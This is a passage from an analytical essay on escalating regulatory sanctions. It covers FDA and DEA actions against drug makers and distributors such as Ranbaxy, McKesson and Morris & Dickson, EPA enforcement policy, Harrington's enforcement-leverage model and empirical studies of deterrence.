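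Recent figures do not show that the NRC often revokes small firms' licences. None of the five orders it counted among its escalated actions in 2024 suspended or revoked a licence. Three were confirmatory orders, one banned an individual and one imposed a fine. The count is incomplete because most American users of radioactive material hold licences from state governments, which enforce their own rules. Revocation would also not close every small firm. A builder that uses a radioactive gauge to test soil could hire a contractor to do the testing, but a company that X-rays pipelines with radioactive sources would probably have to close.

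## Medicines: escalation against suppliers that patients need

When a regulator shuts a drug factory, patients may have no other source of the drug, whereas the owner of a reactor that the NRC keeps shut can buy electricity elsewhere. Two American agencies face this problem. The FDA oversees the quality and safety of medicines, while the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) controls who may handle drugs that people abuse, such as the opioid painkillers oxycodone and hydrocodone. Both can cut a firm off from its market, and both have made exceptions for suppliers they thought patients needed.

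### The FDA's steps

An FDA inspector who finds faults in a drug factory gives the managers a written list of them. The agency then decides whether the faults call for no action, voluntary correction or official action. Official action often starts with a warning letter. The FDA cannot fine a drug company for ordinary manufacturing faults, so its next step depends mostly on where the factory is.

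The FDA can shut a foreign factory out of the American market much faster than it can close an American one. It can issue an import alert against the foreign factory, which lets officials stop its products at the border without examining each shipment. The agency needs no court order for this and can refuse a drug that merely appears to break the rules. To act against a factory in the United States, the FDA has to ask the Justice Department to go to court, either to seize the drugs or to obtain an injunction against the company. Companies often settle injunction cases by accepting a consent decree.

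The FDA can also withdraw its approval of a drug after offering the company a hearing. This is the closest the agency comes to revoking a licence, but it applies to one product at a time, and most withdrawals involve drugs that companies have already stopped selling. The FDA's criminal investigators can open a case at any stage.

When a factory's faults call for official action, the FDA may hold a meeting with it, which is a milder step than sending a warning letter or issuing an import alert. In September 2025, US Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2025) asked the FDA how often it had held a meeting instead since 2020.

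### The DEA's steps

About 1.7 million people and firms hold a DEA registration, the licence normally needed to make, distribute, prescribe or dispense controlled drugs. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) describes the agency's sanctions. For minor faults, such as poor record-keeping, the DEA sends a letter of admonition. For more serious ones, such as failing to report suspicious orders, it can negotiate a memorandum of agreement, which works much like a consent order.

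An order to show cause requires the holder to explain why the DEA should not suspend or revoke the registration. The holder can keep trading until the case ends. An immediate suspension order stops the trade before then, but the DEA must show an imminent danger to public health or safety. In both cases, the holder can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to the head of the agency.

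The DEA cannot impose civil penalties in its own proceedings and typically refers such cases to the Justice Department, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

In fiscal year 2023 the DEA served 143 administrative actions on doctors, pharmacies, manufacturers and distributors (DEA 2024). It removes many more registrations than that. In 2019 the agency said it had taken away about 900 in each of the previous eight years, the Press Herald reported. Between 2010 and 2017 it never issued more than 124 suspension and show-cause orders in a year, so most of the 900 were probably surrendered voluntarily. In a single operation against pharmacies, one DEA field division obtained 134 surrenders and issued only 24 orders to show cause. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's prediction that most offenders would settle early.

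Revocation does not always stop an offender from registering again. A person who loses a registration can apply for a new one the next day, and the DEA must then prove that the applicant should not have it. One of the agency's lawyers told the Inspector General about a doctor who lost his registration for serious misconduct, moved to another state and obtained a new one from a different field division. In another case, the staff who had spent years on the original revocation were too worn out to fight the new application.

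### Ranbaxy's factories

In September 2008 the FDA sent two warning letters to Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian maker of generic drugs, about its factories at Dewas and Paonta Sahib. At the same time it issued an import alert for both factories (FDA, *Questions and Answers on Drugs Manufactured at the Dewas and Paonta Sahib Facilities*). The alert banned imports of more than 30 drugs (Tucker, 2013, *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*). In February 2009 the FDA applied its integrity policy to Paonta Sahib and so stopped reviewing drug applications that relied on the factory's data.

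The consent decree did not come until January 2012. It covered three Indian factories and one in New York State, and named three executives as defendants as well as the companies (PharmTech, 2012). In May 2013 an American subsidiary, Ranbaxy USA, pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and lying to the government (Eban, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'*, 2013). The company paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013).

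As at Davis-Besse, the loss of permission to operate came years before the fines. But the FDA never shut Ranbaxy out of the American market entirely. In November 2011, with the import alert still in force, it approved Ranbaxy's generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which the company made in New Jersey. Because the FDA had acted against particular factories, it could keep out Ranbaxy's suspect drugs while patients got a cheaper version of one of the world's best-selling medicines.

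The decree also made later escalation easier. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA Bans Ranbaxy Laboratories From Manufacturing, Importing Drugs* reported that the FDA could extend the decree's terms to any other Ranbaxy factory that broke the rules, so the agency did not need to negotiate or sue again. It used this power in September 2013 against a fourth Indian factory, Mohali, and later against a fifth, Toansa. FDAnews' *FDA Adds Fourth Indian Site to Ranbaxy's Consent Decree* reported that industry experts took the Mohali decision as a sign that the agency doubted the company's whole culture of quality. Five years of sanctions against some of Ranbaxy's factories had not made all the others comply, although some of the faults at Mohali and Toansa may have predated the guilty plea.

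### Import bans with exemptions

Sun Pharma, another Indian manufacturer, bought Ranbaxy in 2015. In 2022 the FDA banned imports from Sun's own factory at Halol but continued to admit more than a dozen drugs made there. The news organisation ProPublica (2025) revealed that since 2013 the agency had quietly granted such exemptions to more than 20 banned foreign factories, covering over 150 drugs or ingredients, including antibiotics and chemotherapy treatments.

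The FDA said the exemptions prevented shortages of essential medicines and that it required safeguards such as extra testing by the factory before shipment. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than two decades, told ProPublica that the agency believed the drugs were safe. She saw no need to inform the public because the news would have created "some kind of frenzy" among patients who might try to change their prescriptions.

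ProPublica found more than 600 complaints to the FDA about exempted drugs from just three of the factories, including reports of about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. The FDA cautions that such reports are unverified and may not show that a drug caused the harm. They are weak evidence that the exemptions killed anyone, but they would have been a good reason to test the drugs. ProPublica also reported that the agency did not regularly do so.

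Relying on a factory's own tests is risky when the factory has a record of false data. Dinesh Thakur, the former Ranbaxy employee who exposed the company's fraud, objected to the exemptions for this reason. ProPublica reported that FDA inspectors returned to Halol in June 2025, 11 years after their first alarming inspection, and again found dirty equipment and impurities in injectable drugs. The FDA kept both the ban and the exemptions.

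The exemptions also weaken the ban as a deterrent. A banned factory can keep selling only the drugs that its competitors can't supply, so its owner has the least to fear over the products for which patients most need a reliable manufacturer. Secrecy made this worse, because doctors and pharmacists who did not know where an exempted drug came from had no reason to look for another supplier.

Some of the FDA's exemptions may still have been justified, because a cancer patient may be better off with a drug from a badly run factory than with no drug. The agency had more choice about whether to publish the exemptions and test the drugs itself.

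### McKesson's two settlements

McKesson is one of three companies that distribute most American medicines. In 2008 it paid $13.25 million for failing to report hundreds of suspicious orders from internet pharmacies. It also agreed to temporarily stop shipping narcotics from two of its 30 warehouses and promised to monitor orders better. Over the next five years it processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado and reported 16 as suspicious, according to the Department of Justice's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement for Failure to Report Suspicious Orders*.

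The Washington Post reported in December 2017 that some DEA investigators had wanted to revoke several of the company's registrations, fine it more than $1 billion and bring criminal charges. In December 2012 they asked headquarters to suspend the warehouse in Aurora, Colorado, immediately. The agency's lawyers refused because too much time had passed to call the danger immediate. David Schiller, who supervised the investigation, said the lawyers had caused the delay, while a senior official said the Denver office had been late with its documents. In March 2014 the lawyers also declined to issue an order to show cause. The official said such an order would have interfered with settlement talks. The federal prosecutor in Denver said he never saw enough evidence for criminal charges.

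In November 2014 the investigators proposed that McKesson surrender its registrations at five warehouses for two to four years. The company's lawyer called this a "dealbreaker". McKesson would have had to apply for new registrations, undergo new inspections and lose accreditations that state regulators required, whereas after a suspension it would have got the same registrations back.

McKesson also wanted to keep supplying federal prisons, the Indian Health Service and veterans' hospitals. Its contract to supply veterans' hospitals and other sites was worth $31 billion. Imelda Paredes, a DEA official, asked how the government could think the company unfit to supply the public but good enough for veterans. When told that the drug supply would suffer, she wrote, "Find other distributors." She meant McKesson's two main rivals, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen. The DEA had suspended one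 of Cardinal's warehouses in 2012, so giving Cardinal the contract might have replaced one offender with another.

Under the final agreement, signed in January 2017, McKesson paid $150 million, 11 times the 2008 penalty, and accepted an independent monitor. The DEA's *Administrative Memorandum of Agreement* suspended the handling of controlled drugs at Aurora for three years. Warehouses in Livonia, Michigan, and Washington Court House, Ohio, were each suspended for two years but could still supply an approved list of customers. The second suspension was to begin about a month after the first ended. A warehouse in Lakeland, Florida, lost permission to ship one opioid, hydromorphone, for a year.

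A senior DEA official defended the deal with McKesson by saying that the government could have put the company out of business with fines or an indictment, but that it was better to have a large distributor set an example in reporting suspicious orders. But the investigators' proposal would have left at least 25 of the 30 warehouses open, so the government had options between a mild settlement and ruining the company. Senator Maggie Hassan pointed out that McKesson's profit was about $100 million a week, which would make the fine equal to about ten days' profit.

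The first settlement failed to deter McKesson. The DEA official credited the second with making McKesson and other distributors more diligent. That may be true, but by 2017 dozens of states were also preparing to sue the opioid industry, which gave distributors another reason to be careful.

### Why immediate suspensions became rare

The DEA's reluctance to suspend McKesson was part of a wider change. The Inspector General counted the agency's orders for each fiscal year:

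| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspension orders | 24 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 45 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Orders to show cause | 50 | 74 | 65 | 65 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 62 | 56 | 79 |

A former head of the DEA's diversion office attributed the peak to two large operations against Florida clinics and pharmacies that sold opioids freely. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 immediate suspensions from 2010 to 2012, but only one of the 43 issued over the next five years. Outside Florida, the average still fell from about 26 a year to about eight, so the end of those operations explains only part of the decline.

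The courts also made DEA officials more cautious. In February 2012 the agency suspended Cardinal Health's warehouse in Lakeland, and the company asked a federal court to block the suspension until the case was over (Cardinal Health, 2012). The judge did so on the day the DEA served it, because he could not see from the agency's evidence why the danger was imminent. Four weeks later he saw the rest of the evidence and let the suspension stand. According to a DEA lawyer, the judge said he would never have blocked it if the agency had presented everything at the start. A DEA manager involved in the case said suspensions began to slow afterwards.

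In 2016 Congress raised the standard of proof for suspensions, and the DEA now has to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse. This law cannot explain the earlier fall, since suspensions had already dropped to five in 2015.

Disputes inside the agency caused further delays. In March 2015 investigators asked for the immediate suspension of a California doctor who was supplying opioids to three young addicts in exchange for sex. DEA lawyers replied that the file lacked the prescriptions and patient records they needed, although a suspension is supposed to need weaker proof than a prosecution. The investigators took the case to federal prosecutors instead, and the doctor received 30 months in prison. He kept his registration until November 2016, about 20 months after the first request.

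Orders to show cause became more common as suspensions became rarer, but they are a poor substitute in an emergency. From 2010 to 2017, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to decide a case after receiving the judge's recommendation, and the registration holder could keep trading the whole time.

### The revocation of Morris & Dickson

Morris & Dickson, a family-owned wholesaler in Louisiana, was the fourth-largest drug distributor in the country. On 2 May 2018 the DEA suspended its registrations after finding that it had reported only three suspicious opioid orders since 2014. Six days later a federal judge restored them. According to the Associated Press (2018), she ruled that the suspension had created "an imminent danger to public health or safety", which the DEA was supposed to prevent. The company's president said that tens of thousands of patients depended on its supplies,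 and testified that sales had fallen 14 per cent and that the company would fail within days. The DEA withdrew the suspension later that month without explaining why.

It continued with the slower revocation process. In May 2019 the company paid a $22 million civil penalty in a separate case over the same conduct. An administrative law judge recommended revoking both its registrations and sent his decision to the head of the DEA on 26 November 2019, according to FDA Law Blog's *Another Mystery Solved*. The agency's guidelines generally allow 180 days for the final decision. This one took about 1,270 days, under three successive heads of the agency, while the company kept shipping opioids.

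The DEA acknowledged that the case had taken longer than usual but partly blamed Morris & Dickson, which had asked for delays during the pandemic and pursued a settlement. The Associated Press reported that the agency's second-in-command, Louis Milione, had previously consulted for the company. Connections of this kind led Ayres and Braithwaite to want a third party watching the regulator, although this one does not show that Milione influenced the case.

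When the DEA finally ordered the revocation in May 2023, it gave Morris & Dickson 90 days instead of 30 before the order took effect. *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Order* (2023) explained that pharmacies, hospitals and their patients might need to find new suppliers, and that the two sides might still settle. In June a federal appeals court put the order on hold. In February 2024 the company admitted wrongdoing, surrendered one of its two registrations, forfeited $19 million and accepted five years of closer reporting.

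The two payments came to about 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue of $4 billion. Goodman and Mustian (2024) noted in *DEA reverses decision stripping drug distributor of licenses for fueling opioid crisis* that the DEA did not explain why it had changed course. Charles Dorman, the judge who had recommended revocation, told them that the violations were the most blatant of any case he had handled for the agency.

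Some pharmacists were punished much more severely than the wholesalers that supplied them. A pharmacist near New Orleans who had bought more than 4.5 million opioid pills from Morris & Dickson went to prison for six years. In Colorado, a pharmacist supplied by McKesson received a 15-year sentence. A small pharmacy is easier to prosecute than a large company and much easier to replace.

The long threat of revocation may still have changed the company's conduct. Between May 2018 and May 2023 it submitted 41,590 suspicious-order reports, according to Morris & Dickson (2023), and hired new managers. A company trying to save its licence has reason to report every order that looks slightly odd, so the number does not show that it got better at spotting dangerous ones. The DEA was also not well prepared to use the reports. The Inspector General found that its central database held reports from only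 eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Morris & Dickson argued that the agency had told it nobody was acting on its earlier reports. But a distributor is also supposed to hold back a suspicious order until it has resolved its doubts, whether or not anyone at the DEA reads the report.

### Exclusion from Medicare

A drug company can lose most of its American business without losing any licence to make or sell drugs. The Department of Health and Human Services can exclude it from Medicare (which mainly covers people over 65), Medicaid (which covers people on low incomes) and other federal health programmes. Exclusion is mandatory after some convictions, including felony health-care fraud, and then normally lasts at least five years. The company can still sell its drugs, but the programmes will not pay for them. Lawyers called exclusion a corporate death penalty because Medicare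 and Medicaid account for roughly two-fifths of the country's spending on retail prescription drugs, and private customers may also avoid an excluded company.

Prosecutors found a way to obtain a conviction without excluding the manufacturer from federal health programmes. In 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, mostly over the illegal marketing of its painkiller Bextra. The guilty plea came from a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc. CNN reported in 2010 that this subsidiary had never sold a pill and was created in 2007, on the day Pfizer's lawyers and prosecutors agreed on a guilty plea in an earlier case. It could therefore accept exclusion without losing any sales, and Pfizer's drugs stayed in the programmes. Prosecutors told CNN that excluding Pfizer itself would probably have destroyed the company, cutting patients off from its drugs and putting innocent employees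 out of work.

The Purdue case of 2007 ended similarly, with the corporate guilty plea coming from an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, while Purdue Pharma continued to sell OxyContin. Ranbaxy's plea also came from a subsidiary, although its parent company's factories in India had made the adulterated drugs (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*).

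The department often agrees not to exclude a parent company in return for a corporate integrity agreement, a kind of consent order that typically requires five years of training, outside reviews and reports. The threat of exclusion is therefore useful in negotiations even if the department never excludes a large manufacturer. But the threat works only if the company believes exclusion is possible, and each plea by an empty subsidiary makes exclusion seem less likely.

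### Suspending part of a firm

A regulator can address this problem by suspending only part of a firm, such as a single factory, warehouse or product. The firm survives and patients keep most of their supplies, so the regulator can impose the sanction more often.

Suppose a distributor has ten warehouses that each earn $10 million a year. Closing all ten for a year would cost it $100 million, but if the regulator would do so in only one case in 50, the expected loss is $2 million. If the regulator would close just one warehouse in half of all cases, the expected loss is $5 million, so the smaller sanction deters more.

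The calculation changes if the other nine warehouses can take over the closed one's customers. If they keep four-fifths of its business, the suspension costs the firm only $2 million and the expected loss falls to $1 million, half that of the full closure. McKesson's 2017 agreement had this weakness. When a suspended warehouse received an official order form for controlled drugs, it had to pass the order to another McKesson warehouse, which protected the company's sales as well as the customers' supplies. Sending the orders to competitors would have cost McKesson more, provided that the competitors had the stock and could be trusted with it.

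Courts may also accept a partial suspension more readily than a full one. The judge in the Cardinal case eventually let the DEA close one warehouse, while the company-wide suspension of Morris & Dickson lasted six days. These are only two cases, and the DEA's evidence differed between them. But a company with other warehouses finds it harder to argue that closing one will leave patients without medicine.

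A suspension that covers only some products can still threaten a small firm's survival. Although Morris & Dickson lost permission to sell controlled drugs but could still sell everything else, its president said that this would ruin it within days. He had a strong reason to exaggerate, but a pharmacy that prefers to order all its drugs from one wholesaler might well leave if that wholesaler could no longer supply some of them.

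Regulators that use partial suspension also need a way to escalate if the company offends again. McKesson accepted temporary restrictions at two warehouses in 2008, then reoffended. The 2017 agreement allowed the DEA to seek revocation at any of the company's warehouses if it broke the main terms, much as the Ranbaxy decree let the FDA extend its restrictions from one factory to another. Both agencies could therefore escalate without threatening the whole company at once.

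A regulator can make larger suspensions possible by arranging other supplies first. The DEA gave Morris & Dickson's customers 90 days to find other suppliers, although the revocation did not go ahead. For a drug that few factories make, 90 days may be far too short, because a new manufacturer has to build capacity and obtain approval. In their letter to the FDA, Scott and Gillibrand asked what share of the market each exempted manufacturer held. An agency that collected this information before a factory failed an inspection would know which factories it could close and which drugs needed a second supplier.

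## Pollution permits: whether escalation changes conduct

Each of the drug cases shows what one company did after a sanction, but not what it would have done without one. Pollution agencies regulate many thousands of plants, many of which must measure and report their own discharges, so researchers can compare plants that faced different sanctions. Their results support escalation as a way to make limited fines and scarce inspections more effective, but give much less support to the idea that warnings alone change conduct.

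### How the EPA and the states escalate

State agencies issue most American pollution permits and carry out most inspections. The EPA sets national standards, oversees the states and can bring its own cases. A case usually starts with a warning letter or a notice of violation. The agency can then issue a compliance order, which requires the firm to fix the fault by a certain date, or a penalty order, which fines it. The agency can issue either order without going to court, but the fines are limited. In 2025 the EPA could fine a firm at most about $342,000 in its own proceedings under the Clean Water Act, while a court could impose up to about $68,000 per day for each violation. For larger cases, the EPA asks the Justice Department to sue, and most suits end in a consent decree.

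Prosecution is mainly for deliberate violations and lies. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) describes the case of J.H. Baxter, a wood-treatment business in Oregon that evaporated hazardous wastewater into the air for years. Its president knew about the practice and lied to state regulators to hide it. In April 2025 a court sentenced him to 90 days in prison and fined the companies $1.5 million.

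Regulators can also terminate a permit for cause, but they seldom do. A town can't stop producing sewage, so closing its treatment works would send the sewage into the river untreated. A factory can close, but revoking its permit adds little, because discharging without a permit breaks the same law as exceeding the permit's limits, and the regulator may need a court order to stop either. Revocation also ends the permit's limits and reporting duties, whereas a consent decree keeps them in force and adds deadlines, usually with a fine for each day the firm is late.

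A ban on federal contracts partly substitutes for revocation. A criminal conviction under the Clean Water Act or the Clean Air Act makes the offending facility ineligible for federal contracts until the EPA certifies that the firm has corrected the problem. The EPA can also suspend or debar a whole company. It did this to BP in November 2012, after the company agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP kept its existing contracts but could not win new ones. The ban ended in March 2014, when BP accepted five years of outside monitoring, and within days it won new drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. A contract ban can cost a firm a great deal without closing a plant, but it has little effect on a firm that sells nothing to the government.

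### "Compliance first"

In 2025 the EPA told its staff to rely more on the lower steps of the pyramid. In a March memo, Jeffrey Hall, then acting head of enforcement, wrote that enforcement must not shut down any stage of energy production unless the law expressly required it or there was an imminent and substantial threat to health. This removed much of the top of the pyramid for power plants and oil wells.

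In December, Pritzlaff (2025) gave staff broader instructions in *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*. Staff should begin every case by asking how the firm can comply most quickly and efficiently, and turn to formal enforcement when advice and informal steps cannot bring rapid compliance or do not apply. They can start higher up the pyramid in an emergency, when a firm knowingly and repeatedly breaks the law, or when it turns inspectors away.

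So far this resembles responsive regulation, but the memo also makes escalation harder. A finding of violation must be "clear and unambiguous", and if a firm questions how a rule applies to it, staff must refer the question to their superiors. Staff also need approval from the head of enforcement before proposing an outside audit to a firm. Settlements can no longer include supplemental environmental projects, in which a violator pays for something like a local health programme. Pritzlaff argued that demands beyond the law's requirements prolong negotiations and delay compliance. His concern is reasonable, but firms can now also cause delay by claiming that a rule is ambiguous.

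The EPA presented its results for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, as the strongest in years. The table compares them with two earlier years, using the EPA's figures.

| | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance orders | 881 | 707 | 971 |
| Penalty orders | 1,369 | 1,084 | 1,107 |
| Civil cases concluded in court | 104 | 60 | 49 |
| Criminal defendants charged | 183 | 121 | 156 |

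The agency concluded 276 more civil cases than in 2024, and compliance orders account for 264 of the increase. It also concluded more than 300 cases against water systems that had not properly listed their lead pipes. The median cost of such an order to the water system was less than $600, according to Inside Climate News' *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows*.

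Civil penalties totalled $652 million, but 69 per cent came from one case, against the truck maker Hino Motors for falsifying emissions data. The fiscal year also included the last months of the Biden administration. Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA enforcement under President Obama, attributed 93 per cent of the year's civil penalties and required compliance spending to work done under Biden, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*.

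New cases give a better picture of current policy. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump's Second Term* reported 16 civil suits filed for the EPA in the year after the January 2025 inauguration, 76 per cent fewer than in Biden's first year. Sellers, Nost and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release* that the EPA did begin more cases of its own, 1,823 against 1,246 in Biden's last year. But 71 per cent of the cases it both began and settled that year carried no penalty, compared with 18 per cent in Biden's last year. Part of that change reflects lead-pipe cases, in which few people would want to fine a small town heavily for failing to list its pipes, but these cases cannot explain the fall in lawsuits.

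The shift continued in 2026. Penalty orders made up about 60 per cent of the EPA's administrative actions under recent administrations, but Inside Climate News found that compliance orders now made up about that share. By the end of June the agency had lost more than a quarter of its workforce. It can still win large settlements, such as one with the chemical company Chemours over pollution from long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS. That settlement was worth more than $450 million in penalties and other relief, according to Water Online's *EPA Obtains Over $450 Million In Penalties And Relief*.

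None of these figures measures what polluters do. As Heyes warns, an agency that inspects less will find fewer violations, so its published compliance rate may improve while pollution gets worse.

### Harrington's model

Economists had noticed that many American firms seemed to comply even though inspections were rare and fines small. Under Becker's model, hardly any should have complied, because compliance cost more than the expected fine. Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). Like Scholz's game, his model depends on repeated dealings between regulator and firm, but the regulator's main threat is to watch the firm more closely.

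The regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one much more often. A firm in the less-inspected group moves to the other if an inspector catches it breaking the rules, and returns after an inspector finds it compliant.

Suppose compliance costs a firm 10 in each period and the law caps the fine at 8. Inspectors visit watched firms half the time and unwatched firms a tenth of the time. An unwatched violator moves to the watched group but pays no fine. The firm values a cost in the next period at 0.95 of the same cost now.

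A watched firm that violates expects to pay 4 a period (half of 8), much less than the 10 it would spend on compliance. If it looked only at the current period, it would violate. But a violator never leaves the watched group, so it expects to pay 4 every period, forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, that adds up to 4/(1 − 0.95), or 80.

The alternative is to comply while watched and violate once released. Let *W* be the total cost of this strategy for a firm that starts in the watched group, and *U* the cost for one that starts outside it:

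*W* = 10 + 0.95(0.5*U* + 0.5*W*)

*U* = 0.95(0.1*W* + 0.9*U*)

In the first equation, a watched firm pays 10 now and then has an even chance of release. In the second, an unwatched firm pays nothing now and has a one in ten chance of moving to the watched group. Solving them together gives *W* ≈ 47 and *U* ≈ 31. The table compares the firm's options.

| Strategy | Total cost if watched at the start | Total cost if unwatched at the start |
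|---|---|---|
| Comply only while watched | 47 | 31 |
| Always violate | 80 | 52 |
| Always comply | 200 | 200 |

In the current period, complying costs a watched firm 6 more than the expected fine. But it also gives the firm an even chance of moving to a group where its future costs are about 16 lower. After discounting, that chance is worth about 7.7, so the firm complies. At these inspection rates, a watched firm would comply even if complying cost as much as 17, although its expected fine is only 4.

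The regulator could not get this result by treating every firm alike. In the long run, a firm spends about a sixth of its time in the watched group, and inspectors visit it in about one period in six. If they spread the same visits evenly across firms, the expected fine would be about 1.3 a period and no firm would comply. Even if they visited every firm in every period, firms would not comply, because the fine is 8 and compliance costs 10.

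But the firm complies in only one period out of six, because it goes back to violating as soon as the regulator releases it. The regulator can increase compliance by making release harder, up to a point. If only half of successful inspections led to release, the firm would comply about 29 per cent of the time. If only two in five did, complying until release would cost the firm about 87, more than the 80 it costs to violate for ever, so it would stop trying to leave the watched group and keep violating.

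The model also depends on firms caring about the future. In the example, a watched firm complies only if it values the next period at least 0.81 times as much as the current one. Scholz's estimate for an average industrial company was about 0.8, so if a period lasts a year, the average company would fall just below the threshold and violate. More frequent inspections would help, because watched firms could then be released sooner.

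Pollution control is often easier for the regulator in practice than in the model, because a firm that installs a filter to get off the list doesn't usually remove it afterwards. One spell of close scrutiny can then bring years of compliance.

The watched firms must also expect inspections. In the example, they stop complying if inspectors visit less than about 37 per cent of the time. The Environmental Integrity Project found that almost 700 plants had serious air violations dating back nearly three years, and only 12 per cent of them had faced any enforcement action in the past year. Among more than 3,000 facilities with serious water violations at least three years old, the share was 2 per cent. These shares measure enforcement actions rather than inspections, so they cannot be used directly in the model, but they suggest that a firm on the EPA's list of serious violators has little to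 fear from staying there.

### Escalating scrutiny under the Clean Air Act

The EPA calls the worst offenders under the Clean Air Act high-priority violators. These plants face closer scrutiny and larger fines until they resolve their violations. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated how much pollution this system prevents.

"Escalation of Scrutiny" (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses records from 2007 to 2013 on plants in the most polluting industries, including inspections, violations, fines and investments in pollution control. The records do not show what an investment cost each plant or how much its managers disliked being on the EPA's list of high-priority violators, so the paper infers both from what plants did. The EPA's regional offices and the states escalate at different rates, so similar plants faced different consequences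 for staying in violation. If a plant invests soon after joining the list, in a region where listing leads to heavy fines, that is some evidence that its managers want to avoid those fines.

The researchers then simulated a regulator that imposed the same fine for a given violation regardless of the plant's history. With total fines held constant, the damage from pollution rose by 164 per cent. Under escalation, the largest fines fall on plants that have put off investing, and other plants invest earlier to avoid them.

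This is the most direct evidence that escalation changes conduct, but it comes from a simulation, and nobody observed American plants under the flat system. The result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how plant operators look ahead and how well they understand the regulator. The simulation also holds total fines constant, and a supporter of uniform penalties would reply that fines should simply be higher.

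*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment on a related question, whether more frequent inspections improve compliance. It covered 960 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. For a randomly chosen group, the state's pollution regulator doubled its rate of inspection and had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing the plants itself. Those plants became only slightly more compliant.

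The extra random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When the regulator chose, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. These targeted inspections cut pollution by an estimated three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator's main sanction was to close a plant, often by having its water and electricity cut off. It reserved closure for extreme violations, so plants risked little from small breaches even when an inspector found them.

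The experiment supports concentrating on the worst plants. It does not show that operators' fear of joining a watched group improves their conduct, because the regulator chose its targets partly from what it already knew about their pollution.

### What a fine does to other plants

In Harrington's model, a first violation brings no fine, and firms learn nothing from what happens to their neighbours. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that fining one mill strongly affects compliance at others. They used monthly discharge reports from more than 200 large American pulp and paper mills to compare violations in a state before and after its regulator fined a mill for water pollution, allowing for other differences between mills and over time.

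One additional fine on a mill cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills in the state was almost as strong as the effect on the fined mill, apparently because managers took the fine as evidence of how strict the regulator was. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

Most mills already complied most of the time, so the fine removed two-thirds of a fairly small number of violations. The mills also reported their own discharges, and a fine might have led some of them to hide violations. But lying in these reports is a crime, and in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008) Shimshack and Ward found that mills already well within their limits cut their discharges further when enforcement increased. A mill that only wanted to hide violations would have had no reason to make those cuts. One likely reason for them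 is that discharges vary from day to day, so a mill that fears a fine leaves itself a larger margin.

The finding about warnings is awkward for regulators who begin with persuasion. Supporters of the pyramid can reply that warning letters depend on the threat of a fine. If so, a regulator that stops issuing fines also weakens its letters, and mills that never received a letter will notice that the fines have stopped. The EPA's move from penalty orders to compliance orders may therefore reduce deterrence far more than the lost fines would suggest.

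### Evidence from outside pollution control

Workplace-safety enforcement offers some evidence for mixing leniency with severity. Scholz reports that American jurisdictions that imposed fewer but heavier penalties on employers reduced injuries more than those that relied on deterrence throughout. The jurisdictions also differ in their industries and politics, which may account for some of the gap.

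John Braithwaite's website lists a 2016 review by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, *What Works?*, as evidence that responsive regulation is effective. The review combined the results of several dozen studies of how laws, punishments, inspections and other measures affect corporate crime. Single measures had weak or inconsistent effects. Combinations reduced offending more reliably, and the reviewers thought this broadly supported Ayres and Braithwaite.

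Evidence for combining measures supports only part of the enforcement pyramid theory, because a regulator that inspects, advises and fines every violator at once combines measures without escalating. Few of the studies compared one order of sanctions with another.

Braithwaite's own research on nursing homes gives little support to the idea that fear of punishment deters violations. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian homes about how likely and how serious they thought detection and punishment would be, then compared the answers with inspectors' ratings of the homes on 31 standards. Homes whose executives expected punishment, or feared it more, complied hardly any better. Regulators rarely punished anyone in this field, so the study may show only that a weak threat of punishment does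 little to improve compliance.

*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), a follow-up study, examined how inspectors treated nursing home managers. Compliance improved over about two years at homes whose inspectors made their disapproval clear but treated managers with respect, and fell by a similar amount where inspectors treated managers as bad people. If these findings are right, the way an official delivers a warning or a fine may matter as much as its place in the pyramid. But only a few homes had inspectors at either extreme, and nobody assigned the inspectors at random.

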